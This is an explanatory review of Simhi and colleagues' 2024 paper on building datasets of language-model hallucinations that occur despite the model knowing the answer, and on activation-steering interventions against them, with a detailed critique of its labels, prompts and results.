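# Adi Simhi and colleagues' 2024 paper on benchmarks and steering interventions for hallucinations in language models

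## The paper and the problem it addresses

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training on a huge body of text sets the network's weights, the numbers that govern its computation, and the weights come to store a good deal of factual information. Models still give wrong answers, often as fluently as right ones, and researchers call these answers hallucinations. Some occur because the model never learned the fact. Others occur even though the same model answers the same question correctly when the prompt changes a little.

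In *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024), Adi Simhi, Jonathan Herzig, Idan Szpektor and Yonatan Belinkov described a way to collect errors of the stranger kind and used them to study steering, a remedy that changes the numbers inside a model while it produces an answer. Simhi and Belinkov work at the Technion (Israel Institute of Technology), and Herzig and Szpektor at Google Research. According to Technion's *Meet Prof. Yonatan Belinkov*, Belinkov's field is interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

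Simhi and colleagues posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 15 April 2024 and replaced it with a second version on 11 July. The July version names the dataset method WACK, for "Wrong Answer despite having Correct Knowledge". It also states more strongly that steering does well in the attention blocks, which are one part of each layer of the network, and that "dynamic" steering, which acts only where a detector predicts a hallucination, is more robust than steering every input in the same places.

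No conference or journal seems to have published either version. As of December 2025, the *Yonatan Belinkov* page on dblp, a bibliography site that separates conference papers from preprints, listed the paper only as a preprint. The ACL Anthology, which collects papers from the main computational-linguistics conferences, does not include it on its *Adi Simhi* page, which lists one paper from 2023 and two from 2025.

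### Answering with and without a text

What counts as a hallucination depends on the information available to the model. In closed-book question answering, the prompt contains no supporting text, so the model must rely on its parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it can recall from its weights. For example, Simhi and colleagues asked Llama 2, the Meta model used in most of their experiments, which English king is buried in Worcester Cathedral. The model can give the grounded answer, King John, but after three example questions with wrong answers, it gave a hallucinated one, Henry VIII.

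In open-book question answering, the prompt includes a passage, and the model should answer from it. Simhi and colleagues use passages in which a false answer replaces the true one. One passage gives the release date of the film *Holes* as 1995 instead of 2003. If the question is when the film came out, the grounded answer is 1995. A model that recalls the real date and answers 2003 has hallucinated in the paper's sense, even though 2003 is correct.

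A model must therefore recall what it knows to answer a closed-book question, but set that knowledge aside to answer an open-book question of this kind. Its internal states also seem to differ between the two settings, since classifiers that Simhi and colleagues trained to detect hallucinations in one setting did poorly in the other.

### What happens in a transformer layer

Llama 2 is a transformer, as are nearly all large language models. It begins by turning each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, each vector has 768 numbers and the stack has 12 layers. The running vector at each token's position is the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds something to it, in two steps:

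x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Here x is the stream as it enters the layer and x″ the stream as it leaves. (The formulas omit a rescaling of the numbers before each step.)

The attention block carries information between positions. To answer the question about Worcester Cathedral, the model has to bring what it has computed at "Worcester" and "king" to the end of the prompt, where the answer will start. The block has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a weighted mix of information from the current and earlier positions, and the block combines the heads' results into one vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine what it writes next.

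Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations, and steering means changing them. They first run the model on many examples, some with grounded answers and some with hallucinations, and record the activations at a chosen place in the model. They then use the difference between the two groups to derive a steering vector, a direction that leads from hallucinated towards grounded answers. When a new question comes in, they add the vector to the activations and let the model continue, without changing its weights. Much of the method's appeal is that it doesn't require a longer prompt and may not need an outside source of information.

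The component is the place where researchers add the vector. It can be the output of the attention block, of a single head, or of the MLP, or it can be the residual stream itself. Since the model adds the MLP's output directly to the stream, adding a given vector to that output has the same effect as adding it to the stream immediately afterwards. Any difference between those two components in an experiment must come from the vectors, which researchers compute from different activations, the choice of layers, or the strength of the intervention.

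### Objections to earlier work

Several groups had already steered models away from false answers by early 2024. Simhi and colleagues objected that these studies used setups too different for anyone to compare their results. If one method does better than another, the reason may be the component being steered, the strength of the steering or the test questions. Earlier results also conflict on whether fine-tuning, a further round of training on more specific data, makes a model easier to steer. Simhi and colleagues also objected that most of the work had looked only at the closed-book setting, which leaves out cases where a model ignores a text it has been given.

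The second complaint was that the usual datasets sort answers into right and wrong without distinguishing whether the model could have answered correctly. This groups questions the model could never have answered with questions it answers correctly when the prompt is slightly different. Simhi and colleagues held that this mixing makes interventions "misguided", and they designed their study to separate the two kinds of question.

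### The three knowledge types

For a given model, they divide questions into three types:

1. The model does not know the answer.
2. The model holds the right answer as one of several candidates, without a firm preference for it.
3. The model knows the answer, though it may still produce a wrong one.

To "know" an answer is to pass a practical test: the model has to produce it in at least four of five sampled attempts.

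The case for building a benchmark from type 3 alone rests on the fact that a steering vector cannot supply the answer to a particular question. Simhi and colleagues compute one direction from many questions and add it whatever the new question is. That direction cannot hold the fact that King John is buried in Worcester Cathedral, because it has to serve hundreds of other questions with other answers. So if Llama 2 answers Henry VIII without the vector and King John with it, the name must have come from the model's own weights. If the weights do not contain the name, steering cannot bring it out, and the failure would not show whether the steering was any good. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, an October 2024 follow-up by the same four authors, recommends looking the answer up or declining to give one when the model does not know it.

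Simhi and colleagues write that steering on questions with several candidate answers "might be possible but seems unlikely". They set these questions aside too, which leaves only the questions that the model can answer.

Mixed data would also cause problems earlier, in computing the vector. If most of the hallucinations in the sample come from ignorance and most of the grounded answers from knowledge, the difference between the two groups will partly reflect how familiar the questions are. Adding that difference to the activations may make the model behave as if a question were familiar, which is undesirable when it does not know the answer.

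### How well the argument holds

The steering vectors in this paper add no facts to the model, but other steering vectors can. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, which the 2024 paper cites, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) searched for vectors that would each make the smallest GPT-2 produce one particular sentence. They started each vector from random numbers and adjusted it step by step to make its sentence more probable, while keeping the model's weights fixed. When they added the vectors after the attention step of the sixth layer, GPT-2 reproduced the target sentences perfectly, scoring 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between two texts. Adding them only at the first token still gave 99.8. The score fell to 34 when the vectors were added before the first layer, and to 7 when they were added just before the final output step.

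A few hundred numbers can encode a whole sentence, including its facts, if they are fitted to that sentence. In the work of Simhi and colleagues, many questions share one vector, which keeps the facts out because the details of any single question largely average out. This reasoning would not apply to a method that computed a new vector for each question.

The premise that steering can only draw on what the model already holds also applies less to open-book questions than to closed-book ones. In the *Holes* example, the prompt contains the grounded answer, so the model can copy it, and steering can bring it out, whether or not the weights contain anything about the film. Restricting the data to questions the model can answer from memory instead ensures that a remembered answer competes with the passage. That is a sensible way to study such conflicts, but it does not follow from the premise.

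It is also hard to tell what a model does not know. If five attempts fail to produce the right answer, the weights might lack it, or the model might only rarely produce it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), including Belinkov, Szpektor and Herzig, asked three models about 1,700 closed-book questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They measured knowledge of an answer as the fraction of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one scored higher. The scores came either from the model's output probabilities or from a linear classifier that reads its internal activations. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers added the true answer to the candidates by hand, and for 9% of the questions the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced it.

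A test with five samples would label those questions "does not know". Intervening on the activations may help most with these questions, since the activations contain a signal that the output lacks. Gekhman and colleagues showed, however, that a classifier can recognise the right answer once someone supplies it. Getting a model to produce that answer unprompted is harder, and their ranking result does not show that steering could do it. The 2024 benchmark keeps questions the model can answer, as intended, but it also discards some that the model may know.

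The paper is weakest on questions with several candidate answers, and there may be many such questions. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that on DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia, Llama-3-8B's top-ranked answer was right 17.2% of the time, but the right answer was among its top five 57.9% of the time. So in about two fifths of cases, the right answer ranked second to fifth. To correct these cases, a shared vector would have to raise the right candidate above the wrong ones across many questions, which requires a direction in the activations that tracks correctness in general. That is harder than undoing the influence of three bad examples in a prompt. Some of the right answers in the top five will also be lucky guesses.

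Simhi and colleagues never test these questions separately. They come closest in an appendix, where they steer a more ordinary mixture of 200 hallucinations, 200 grounded answers and 200 questions from a leftover group labelled "else", with each group weighted by its share of the full data. For Llama 2, the leftover group makes up 63% of the closed-book questions and 66% of the open-book ones. It almost certainly includes questions whose answers the model has not learned or has only partly learned. The three groups add up to the same totals for both models in the paper, 16,310 closed-book and 13,500 open-book questions, and the totals would differ between the models if Simhi and colleagues had removed the questions each model had not learned before counting.

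On this mixture they found trends similar to those in the main experiments, but weaker. Steering could have had no effect on the leftover group, which would dilute the average, or it could have helped with a few of the half-known questions. The results in the appendix are roughly consistent with either explanation, so "unlikely" remains a judgement. In the October follow-up, the authors describe knowledge as a spectrum, concede that the causes of error are harder to diagnose in its middle, and restrict that study to the two ends.

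## How to build a dataset of wrong answers to questions the model can answer

In the WACK procedure, researchers first find the questions that a particular model can answer, then ask it those questions again in a prompt that may cause a wrong answer.

### Testing what the model knows

For the first stage, *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* uses repeated sampling. Sampling picks each token at random, in proportion to the probability the model gives it, so the same question can get different answers. Lowering a setting called temperature reduces this variety by favoring the most probable tokens. Simhi and colleagues drew five answers of up to 20 tokens per question at temperature 0.8 and counted how many were right. They classed questions with four or five right answers as type 3 (known), those with one to three as type 2, and those with none as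 type 1. They kept only type 3 questions and removed any with answers longer than five tokens.

How strict this is depends on how often the model gets a question right. If that happens with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing is

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

A question the model answers correctly 60% of the time has about a 34% chance of passing the test, compared with about 74% for one it answers correctly 80% of the time and about 92% for one it answers correctly 90% of the time. A question it answers correctly 20% of the time has a 33% chance of yielding no right answer in five attempts.

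According to the appendix, the attempts use beam search, which develops several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable. Because beam search tends to return the model's most probable answer, p will lie closer to 0 or 1 than with plain sampling, and fewer questions will fall in the doubtful range.

### Labelling open-book questions

The open-book questions and their altered passages come from DisentQA, a dataset by Ella Neeman and colleagues. Each example has a question q, a passage c, a parametric answer a_p (the one the model should remember) and a contextual answer a_c (the one in the altered passage). Simhi and colleagues first run the knowledge test without the passage, counting the parametric answer as right. They then add the passage and calculate

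s = Rank(a_p | q, c) − Rank(a_c | q, c)

The rank is a token's place when the model's vocabulary is sorted from most to least probable, so a lower rank means a more probable token. For answers of several tokens, Simhi and colleagues use the first token at which the two answers differ. They label the example grounded if s is 1 or more, which means the model favors the passage's answer, and a hallucination if s is −1 or less, which means it favors the answer from its memory.

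One question is how many chromosomes a human diploid cell has. The true answer is 46, but the altered passage gives 2. Llama 2 splits numbers into digits, so the comparison is between "4" and "2". If the model ranks "4" first and "2" third with the passage in the prompt, then s = 1 − 3 = −2, and 46 counts as a hallucination. If the ranks were swapped, s would be 2, and the false answer would count as grounded.

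Most people would not call 46 a hallucination. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, would not either, because it uses the term for factually incorrect output. The case for the 2024 usage is that the false passage stands in for any text that ought to override the model's memory, such as a document newer than its training data. Altering old passages is an easy way to create thousands of conflicts between text and memory. But the label measures faithfulness to a source, so "unfaithful" would have been a clearer word for the answers that fail.

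The quality of the passages is a more serious problem, because the alterations replace the answer but not the surrounding facts. The chromosome passage still says that a person gets 23 chromosomes from each parent, so a model that answers 46 may have taken more of the passage into account than one that answers 2. Another passage says the first Looney Tunes cartoon was "released in Tomorrow", and a third dates the end of the series *Monk* to "December 4, season 1". A reader would suspect a mistake in these texts and rely on memory instead. Some of the open-book "hallucinations" are therefore sensible responses to faulty text, and steering a model away from them would make it more likely to accept errors.

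### Labelling closed-book questions

In the closed-book setting, misleading examples replace the altered passage. Simhi and colleagues took 20,000 random questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of quiz questions. They used ChatGPT to write 20 bad-shots, which are short questions with plausible wrong answers, and a matching good-shot for each. For the question of which element has the symbol H, the good-shot gives hydrogen and the bad-shot gives helium. A few of the bad-shots are hardly wrong. One gives the speed of light as 300,000 kilometres per second, the usual rounding, and another gives the number of planets as nine, as most textbooks did until 2006.

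They put three bad-shots before each test question, then three good-shots, and compare the rank of the right answer, a_g, in the two cases:

s = Rank(a_g | bad-shots) − Rank(a_g | good-shots)

If s is 0, the bad-shots made no difference and the question counts as grounded. If s is 1 or more and the model answered correctly after the good-shots, the question counts as a hallucination. Simhi and colleagues discard all other questions.

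In one example, the bad-shots give J.K. Rowling as the author of *To Kill a Mockingbird*, 1 as the smallest prime number and Isaac Newton as the discoverer of penicillin. Llama 2 is then asked "Which colour lies between red and yellow in the visible spectrum?" and answers "Green". Because it was using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, "Orange" ranked second at best. If "Orange" is a single token that ranked first after the good-shots, s is at least 1 and the example is a hallucination.

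For longer answers, the rank in the formula is an average over all the tokens, which makes the threshold harder to reach. A four-token answer has to fall four places in total, while a one-token answer has to fall only one. If just one token of the four-token answer slips from first to second, the model will write something else, yet s is only 0.25 and the question drops out of the dataset. The ranks may also fail to match what the model writes in the open-book data, because the model might write neither of the two answers being compared.

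### How many questions received each label

Simhi and colleagues ran the procedure on Llama-2-7B and on Goat-7B, a fine-tuned version of it. In the table, "else" is the leftover group.

| Setting | Model | Grounded | Hallucination | Else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book (TriviaQA) | Llama-2-7B | 4,553 | 1,451 | 10,306 |
| Closed-book (TriviaQA) | Goat-7B | 2,618 | 1,507 | 12,185 |
| Open-book (DisentQA) | Llama-2-7B | 1,673 | 2,869 | 8,958 |
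| Open-book (DisentQA) | Goat-7B | 3,019 | 1,261 | 9,220 |

In the open-book rows, two different tokens cannot share a place in the ranking, so s is practically never 0, and nearly every question that passes the knowledge test must get one of the two labels. The "else" group should then consist almost entirely of questions that failed the test. If so, Llama 2 passed the knowledge test on about 34% of the questions and ranked the memorized answer above the passage's on 63% of those. Goat passed on about 32% and ranked the memorized answer higher on only 29% of those.

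On the closed-book questions the difference is reversed, with hallucinations making up 37% of Goat's labelled questions and 24% of Llama 2's. Both differences would make sense if fine-tuning had made Goat give more weight to the prompt, since that would help when the prompt contains a passage to follow and hurt when it contains three wrong answers.

For the experiments, Simhi and colleagues drew 1,000 examples of each label from each dataset, so half of the test data are hallucinations, whatever their natural proportion.

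### A prompt that asks for a wrong answer

The closed-book procedure's labels could be unreliable because the bad-shot prompts put "wrong answer:" instead of "answer:" before both the wrong answers and the blank that the model has to fill. The prompt about the colours ends with the question and then "wrong answer:", so a model that writes "Green" there is following the prompt.

On this view, the labels are close to backwards. The hallucinations are cases where Llama 2 followed a prompt that called for a wrong answer, and the 4,553 grounded questions are mostly ones where it gave the right answer despite that prompt. A steering vector computed from the two groups might then point towards ignoring the prompt and have little to do with truthfulness.

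The 2024 paper is inconsistent about the wording. It uses "wrong answer:" in its description of the method, its illustration of a prompt and all three sample prompts, but "answer:" in the appendix's full list of bad-shots. The sample prompts are better evidence of the wording used, because they show what Llama 2 received when it produced the published hallucinations.

Changing the label would remove only part of the difficulty, because a model trained to continue text is likely to continue a pattern of three wrong answers. In the October 2024 follow-up, where the bad-shots do use "answer:", Simhi and colleagues defend such prompts on the grounds that they imitate real mistakes, since users write false things and a model's own earlier errors stay in the conversation. They cite work by Muru Zhang and colleagues on "snowballing", in which a model gives a wrong answer and then generates a false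 explanation for it. The defence is reasonable but limited, because three unrelated quiz questions, all answered wrongly, are not much like a conversation with one mistake in it. A better reply to the objection is to test whether the errors persist when the prompt contains no wrong answers.

### A stricter test of knowledge

The follow-up introduced the labels HK+, for hallucinations despite knowledge, and HK-, for hallucinations from lack of knowledge. It dropped the open-book setting and the rank formulas. Simhi and colleagues generated six answers to each question, one by greedy decoding and five by sampling at temperature 0.5. Each answer was up to five tokens long and followed three good-shots. If all six answers were right, they counted the model as knowing the answer, and if none were, they labelled the question HK-. They set aside questions with one to five right answers. They then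 asked the known questions again in an altered prompt and took one greedy answer to each. They labelled that answer factually correct if it contained the right answer and HK+ if it didn't.

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues used three newer models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, with questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Each model answered about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and about a third of the Natural Questions correctly all six times. Only 3% to 5% of questions fell in the middle.

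That middle group is small partly because the temperature is low. Suppose a model gives one single-token answer a probability of 80% and another 20%. Temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the first to 94%, so all five samples give that answer 74% of the time. If it is wrong and the other answer is right, the question usually ends up as HK-, even though the right answer had a 20% probability.

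To check how much these settings matter, Simhi and colleagues relabelled 1,000 TriviaQA questions using different temperatures, numbers of answers, answer lengths and example questions. On average, any two set-ups gave the same label to 92% to 94% of questions. Agreement was lowest, at about 80%, when the prompt had no examples. The test is fairly stable, but more sensitive to the form of the prompt than to sampling details.

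### Prompts without wrong examples

The first version of the follow-up added one alternative to the bad-shots, a story about two students, Alice and Bob. Alice is smarter, and Bob, who will be answering, needs only two right answers out of four to pass a hard test. The text includes deliberate misspellings such as "acheive" and "guss". This prompt contains no wrong answers to imitate, but it implies that poor answers are acceptable.

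A revised version added two kinds of prompt that give no such hint. The "truthful" prompts ask for accuracy, as in "Deliver answers that are both truthful and exact." The "persona" prompts imitate speakers asking for help, such as a shy student or a nervous grandmother. Across all four kinds of prompt, the revision reports HK+ in 4% to 24% of known questions.

*HACK* left out the bad-shots and added "realistic" prompts. Simhi and colleagues wrote 56 of these, some modelled on real users' requests and others on standard advice for writing prompts, and reported results for ten. People in a small survey rated them as neutral, and as clearly more neutral than prompts written to make a model misbehave. The table gives HK+ as a percentage of known questions. The bad-shot figures are calculated from the counts in the follow-up, and the others come from *HACK*.

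| Questions | Model | Bad-shots | Alice and Bob | Persona | Truthful | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Gemma | 15.9 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| TriviaQA | Llama | 10.6 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | 18.3 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Natural Questions | Gemma | 23.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| Natural Questions | Llama | 15.7 | 13.9 | 12.6 | 11.9 | 10.6 |
| Natural Questions | Mistral | 21.8 | 12.3 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 9.2 |

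Without the bad-shots, the rates run from roughly 4% to 14%. The objection was therefore right about many of the errors, since bad-shots produce about four times as many from Gemma on TriviaQA as the truthful prompts do, but it does not explain the rest. For example, Llama correctly names the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the knowledge test but answers "Arctic fox" when the prompt asks for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses. The story of Alice and Bob produces only slightly more errors than neutral prompts do, so permission to do badly cannot be the main cause either.

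*HACK* reports the same counts of known questions as the revised follow-up, and the same persona and Alice-and-Bob rates, so only its realistic prompts provide new evidence on how common HK+ is.

It is also unclear how much the wording of these prompts contributes. The knowledge test puts three example questions before the real one and the neutral prompts put only one, which alone may change some answers. Knowledge labels already shift for 6% to 8% of questions when the test settings change, which is about the size of the effect under study. Marking errors seem to matter less. When Simhi and colleagues read 40 randomly chosen answers labeled as hallucinations, only one was a correct answer in different words. The safest conclusion from the neutral rates is that small changes to a prompt, for whatever reason, make these models miss 4% to 14% of the questions they had just answered correctly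 six times.

### How far the errors overlap between models

Building a separate dataset for each model is worthwhile only if models go wrong on different questions. Both later papers use Jaccard similarity to measure the overlap between two sets of questions. It is the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one, and it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets.

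The models' knowledge overlaps a good deal, with a similarity of about 0.8 on TriviaQA and 0.6 on Natural Questions, but their errors overlap much less. Among questions that both models in a pair know, the similarity between their HK+ sets is 0.1 to 0.36 in the revised follow-up and 0.09 to 0.16 in *HACK*. If the two sets are the same size, the *HACK* figures mean that the models share between a sixth and just over a quarter of their errors.

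(*HACK* describes the denominator for this comparison as all the questions that both models know. That cannot be right, at least for TriviaQA. Gemma's HK+ cases there come to about 5% of such questions at most, so no pair that includes Gemma could reach 0.09. The denominator was presumably the questions on which at least one of the two models hallucinated.)

The overlap is still larger than chance would produce. If two models each went wrong on a random 10% of the questions they both know, the similarity would be about 0.05. Some questions seem easy for any model to get wrong, but a dataset built for Llama would miss most of Gemma's errors.

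The errors also change with the prompt. When Simhi and colleagues kept the model the same and compared HK+ sets from different kinds of prompt, the similarity was 0.29 to 0.47, so roughly half the errors carry over between sets of equal size. That is well above the overlap between models, which supports building a dataset for each model. But such a dataset records how a model fails under one kind of prompt, and a large part of it would be different under another.

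## How to steer a model away from a wrong answer, and what worked

Simhi and colleagues steer an answer with a single addition to the model's activations:

v′ = v + αd

Here v is the activation at a chosen layer and component, d is the steering vector for that place, and α sets the strength.

Simhi and colleagues computed the steering direction d in two ways. The mass-mean direction is the average activation of the grounded examples minus the average of the hallucinated ones. The classifier direction is perpendicular to the flat boundary that a linear classifier fits between the two groups.

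Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two grounded examples give (2, 1) and (6, 5), and two hallucinated ones give (0, 1) and (4, 5). The averages are (4, 3) and (2, 3), so the mass-mean vector is (2, 0). The best boundary is the line where the two numbers are equal, since the first number is larger in both grounded examples and smaller in both hallucinated ones. The classifier's vector therefore raises the first number and lowers the second. Scaled to the mass-mean vector's length, it is about (1.4, −1.4).

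A new question with activation (1, 2) falls on the hallucinated side. With α = 1, the mass-mean vector moves it to (3, 2) and the classifier's vector moves it to about (2.4, 0.6), both across the boundary. With α = 5, the mass-mean vector moves it to (11, 2), far from every activation in the sample. The strength α matters because the later layers of a real model may not work properly on activations so unlike the usual ones.

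### Earlier methods

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a classifier on each attention head of LLaMA-7B and steered the 48 heads whose classifiers best separated true answers from false ones. They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 30.5% to 42.3% with the mass-mean direction and to 34.8% with the classifiers' directions. As steering got stronger, the score rose and then fell. Truthfulness can rise while answers become less useful, because a model that always answers "I have no comment" is perfectly truthful.

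Several groups then varied the method. In *Truth Forest* (2023), Chen, Sun and colleagues combined several perpendicular directions for each head. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) used small neural networks instead of linear classifiers to choose the heads. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark intervened on the residual stream in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), as did Andy Zou and colleagues in *Representation Engineering* (2023). In *TruthX* (2024), Shaolei Zhang, Tian Yu and Yang Feng steered attention and MLP outputs along a direction learned by an auto-encoder, a network that compresses activations and then reconstructs them.

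The earlier work was closer to Simhi and colleagues' proposals than their overview suggests. The overview describes all these methods as computing their vectors post-answer, from text that already includes the answer, and presents dynamic steering as new. But Chen and colleagues cut each training answer off at a random point, so their vectors partly reflected the model's state midway through an answer. For LLaMA-7B, this step alone raised the combined score from 29.6% to 49.7%. One version of *Representation Engineering* computes a new vector for every input by running the input with two contrasting prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The overview also lists *Representation Engineering* under mass-mean directions, although that work relied mainly on principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most.

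### Design and measures

Simhi and colleagues used 70% of each dataset's 2,000 examples for training, 10% for validation and 20% (400 questions) for testing. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds and averaged the results. They started with dynamic steering, using a pre-answer, mass-mean vector and α = 5, and changed one choice at a time. This keeps the number of experiments manageable but can miss combinations that work well.

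They measured three things:

- Classification accuracy is the share of test questions that meet the rank condition for a grounded answer. Half the test questions carry that label, so it starts at 50%.
- Generation accuracy is the share for which the model writes the grounded answer within 20 tokens of greedy decoding. In the open-book setting, the text must also leave out the remembered answer.
- Wiki perplexity is a check for damage, computed on the first 100 tokens of 100 random Wikipedia articles.

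For N tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. Llama 2 scores 8.39 without steering, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time.

### How well the detectors work

Dynamic steering needs a detector at each place where it might act. Simhi and colleagues used linear support vector machines, which put the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples of each. Before the model answers, these detectors beat chance at most layers but are "still far from perfect". Detectors on the residual stream do slightly better than the rest, and those on single attention heads do somewhat worse, especially on closed-book questions.

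When the answer is appended to the open-book prompt, detection accuracy exceeds 90% in most layers and components. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the appended answer comes from the passage in grounded examples and from the model's memory in hallucinated ones. A detector could therefore score well just by detecting whether the answer appears in the passage.

Detectors don't transfer between the two settings, so each kind of question needs its own set. On the open-book data, detectors trained on Goat's activations beat chance at every layer of Llama 2, but they were much less accurate than detectors trained on Llama 2's own activations.

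### Where to add the vector

The table gives the results for Llama 2 at α = 5. "Class." is classification accuracy and "Gen." is generation accuracy, both in percent, and "PPL" is Wiki perplexity.

| Component | Steering | Open-book class. | Open-book gen. | Open-book PPL | Closed-book class. | Closed-book gen. | Closed-book PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.0 | 8.25 | 8.39 | 50.0 | 49.42 | 8.39 |
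| Attention | Static | 65.33 | 23.0 | 8.97 | 56.25 | 57.0 | 8.33 |
| Attention | Dynamic | 65.0 | 20.25 | 11.04 | 55.83 | 55.58 | 8.38 |
| Heads | Static | 50.92 | 11.17 | 8.64 | 50.83 | 51.42 | 8.37 |
| Heads | Dynamic | 66.67 | 20.58 | 10.53 | 50.33 | 49.75 | 8.39 |
| MLP | Static | 51.08 | 12.42 | 9.78 | 49.58 | 50.08 | 8.62 |
| MLP | Dynamic | 54.5 | 10.08 | 29.45 | 49.83 | 49.42 | 8.49 |
| Residual | Static | 81.33 | 0.5 | 2,465.4 | 77.83 | 13.92 | 86.1 |
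| Residual | Dynamic | 59.25 | 13.92 | 59.27 | 61.83 | 62.17 | 8.52 |

Dynamic steering of the attention block raised open-book generation accuracy from 8.25% to 20.25%, and steering single heads did about as well. On closed-book questions, steering attention raised accuracy from 49.42% to 55.58%, while steering the heads or the MLP produced almost no gain. The model hallucinates on only half of the test questions, so a six-point gain means steering corrected about one in eight of those, after subtracting any grounded answers it made wrong.

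Simhi and colleagues recommend steering the attention block in both settings, but in the closed-book setting, dynamic steering of the residual stream did better. It reached 62.17% for Llama 2, correcting about a quarter of the hallucinations, and 71.92% for Goat, compared with 57.67% for attention steering. Perplexity rose only slightly for Llama 2, from 8.39 to 8.52, and fell slightly for Goat, from 11.12 to 11.07.

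Simhi and colleagues favor attention steering because, as α increases, it keeps improving on closed-book questions without raising perplexity, while residual steering quickly loses accuracy and raises perplexity. Attention steering is therefore safer when nobody has tuned α, but someone who can tune it has good reason to try the residual stream first on questions like these.

The same α also doesn't mean the same strength in each component. Each attention and MLP output is added to the residual stream, so if every prompt ends with the same token, the stream's mass-mean vector at a given layer is the sum of the mass-mean vectors for all those outputs up to that layer. Steering with five times this sum will usually be a much larger change than steering with five times one block's vector. It would be fairer to use the best α for each component, or to compare components at equal perplexity.

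The open-book gains are harder to interpret because the labels and the generated answers barely match. Half of the test questions are labelled as grounded, meaning Llama 2 ranks the passage's answer above the remembered one. But without steering, it writes the passage's answer and not the remembered one on only 33 of the 400 questions (8.25%). Even if all 33 are in the grounded half, Llama 2 fails to do this on at least 167 questions labelled as grounded. It may write neither answer, or mention both.

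Attention steering adds about 48 successes to those 33. All 48 could come from the grounded half, for example if steering made Llama 2 more likely to give a short answer in the expected form. The rise in classification accuracy from 50% to 65% does suggest steering changed the model's preference on some hallucinations, but the averages don't show how many hallucinated answers became grounded ones in the generated text. The closed-book data don't have this problem, since generation accuracy there starts at 49.42%, almost exactly the share of grounded questions.

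### Steering every input or only some

In static steering, Simhi and colleagues chose the five layers with the most accurate detectors, or the 50 best heads, and steered them for every input. In dynamic steering, they steered only where a detector had an accuracy above 65% and predicted a hallucination for that input. Dynamic steering is meant to leave the model alone when it is already likely to give a grounded answer.

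Static and dynamic steering differ most on the residual stream. Static steering produced the highest open-book classification accuracy in the table, 81.33%, but its generation accuracy was 0.5% and its perplexity was 2,465. The model had stopped producing sensible text. When asked when *Holes* came out, it repeated "Hol", and when asked which city has the Manneken Pis statue, it started counting from 1. With dynamic steering, it correctly answered "Brussels" to the second question.

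Classification accuracy can stay high in a broken model because it compares only the ranks of two answers. If steering pushes the passage's answer down to 5,000th place and the remembered answer to 6,000th, the question counts as a success, although the model will write neither.

For the other components, static steering usually had slightly better generation accuracy, except for the heads on open-book questions, where dynamic steering reached 20.58% and static steering 11.17%. So the results strongly support dynamic steering for the residual stream at α = 5, but only weakly elsewhere. A smaller α might have made static residual steering usable too.

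In the open-book setting, dynamic steering also did more damage than static steering at every component except the residual stream. For the MLP, perplexity rose to 29.45 with dynamic steering and to 9.78 with static. This is odd because dynamic steering should intervene less. A likely reason is that it has no limit on the number of places it can steer. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and if most of their detectors pass the threshold and wrongly predict a hallucination on a Wikipedia article, steering vectors are added in far more than five places.

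When Simhi and colleagues tried a threshold of 70% on the validation data for closed-book questions, attention, MLP and head steering all scored exactly 50%, the same as no steering, probably because few or no detectors passed. The weak closed-book result for single heads at a 65% threshold may therefore come from poor detectors, in which case it is little evidence about whether heads are a good place to steer.

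Another problem is that Simhi and colleagues chose the detector threshold and the number of static layers by classification accuracy on 200 validation examples with one seed, even though they warn that this measure is a poor guide to what the model writes. In the closed-book setting, the attention, MLP and head scores together were almost the same with three layers as with five. They chose five because the residual stream's classification accuracy rose from 68.5% to 82%. On the test data, the resulting five-layer version had a generation accuracy of 13.92%, far below the unsteered model.

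### Computing the vector before or after the answer

A post-answer vector comes from activations at the end of a finished answer, but steering has to work before the answer exists. Simhi and colleagues therefore proposed pre-answer vectors, computed from activations just before the model answers. On open-book questions, the two kinds had similar classification accuracy, but pre-answer vectors gave better generation accuracy and lower perplexity in almost all cases. Single attention heads were the best component to steer with post-answer vectors, while the attention block did about as well as single heads with pre-answer vectors.

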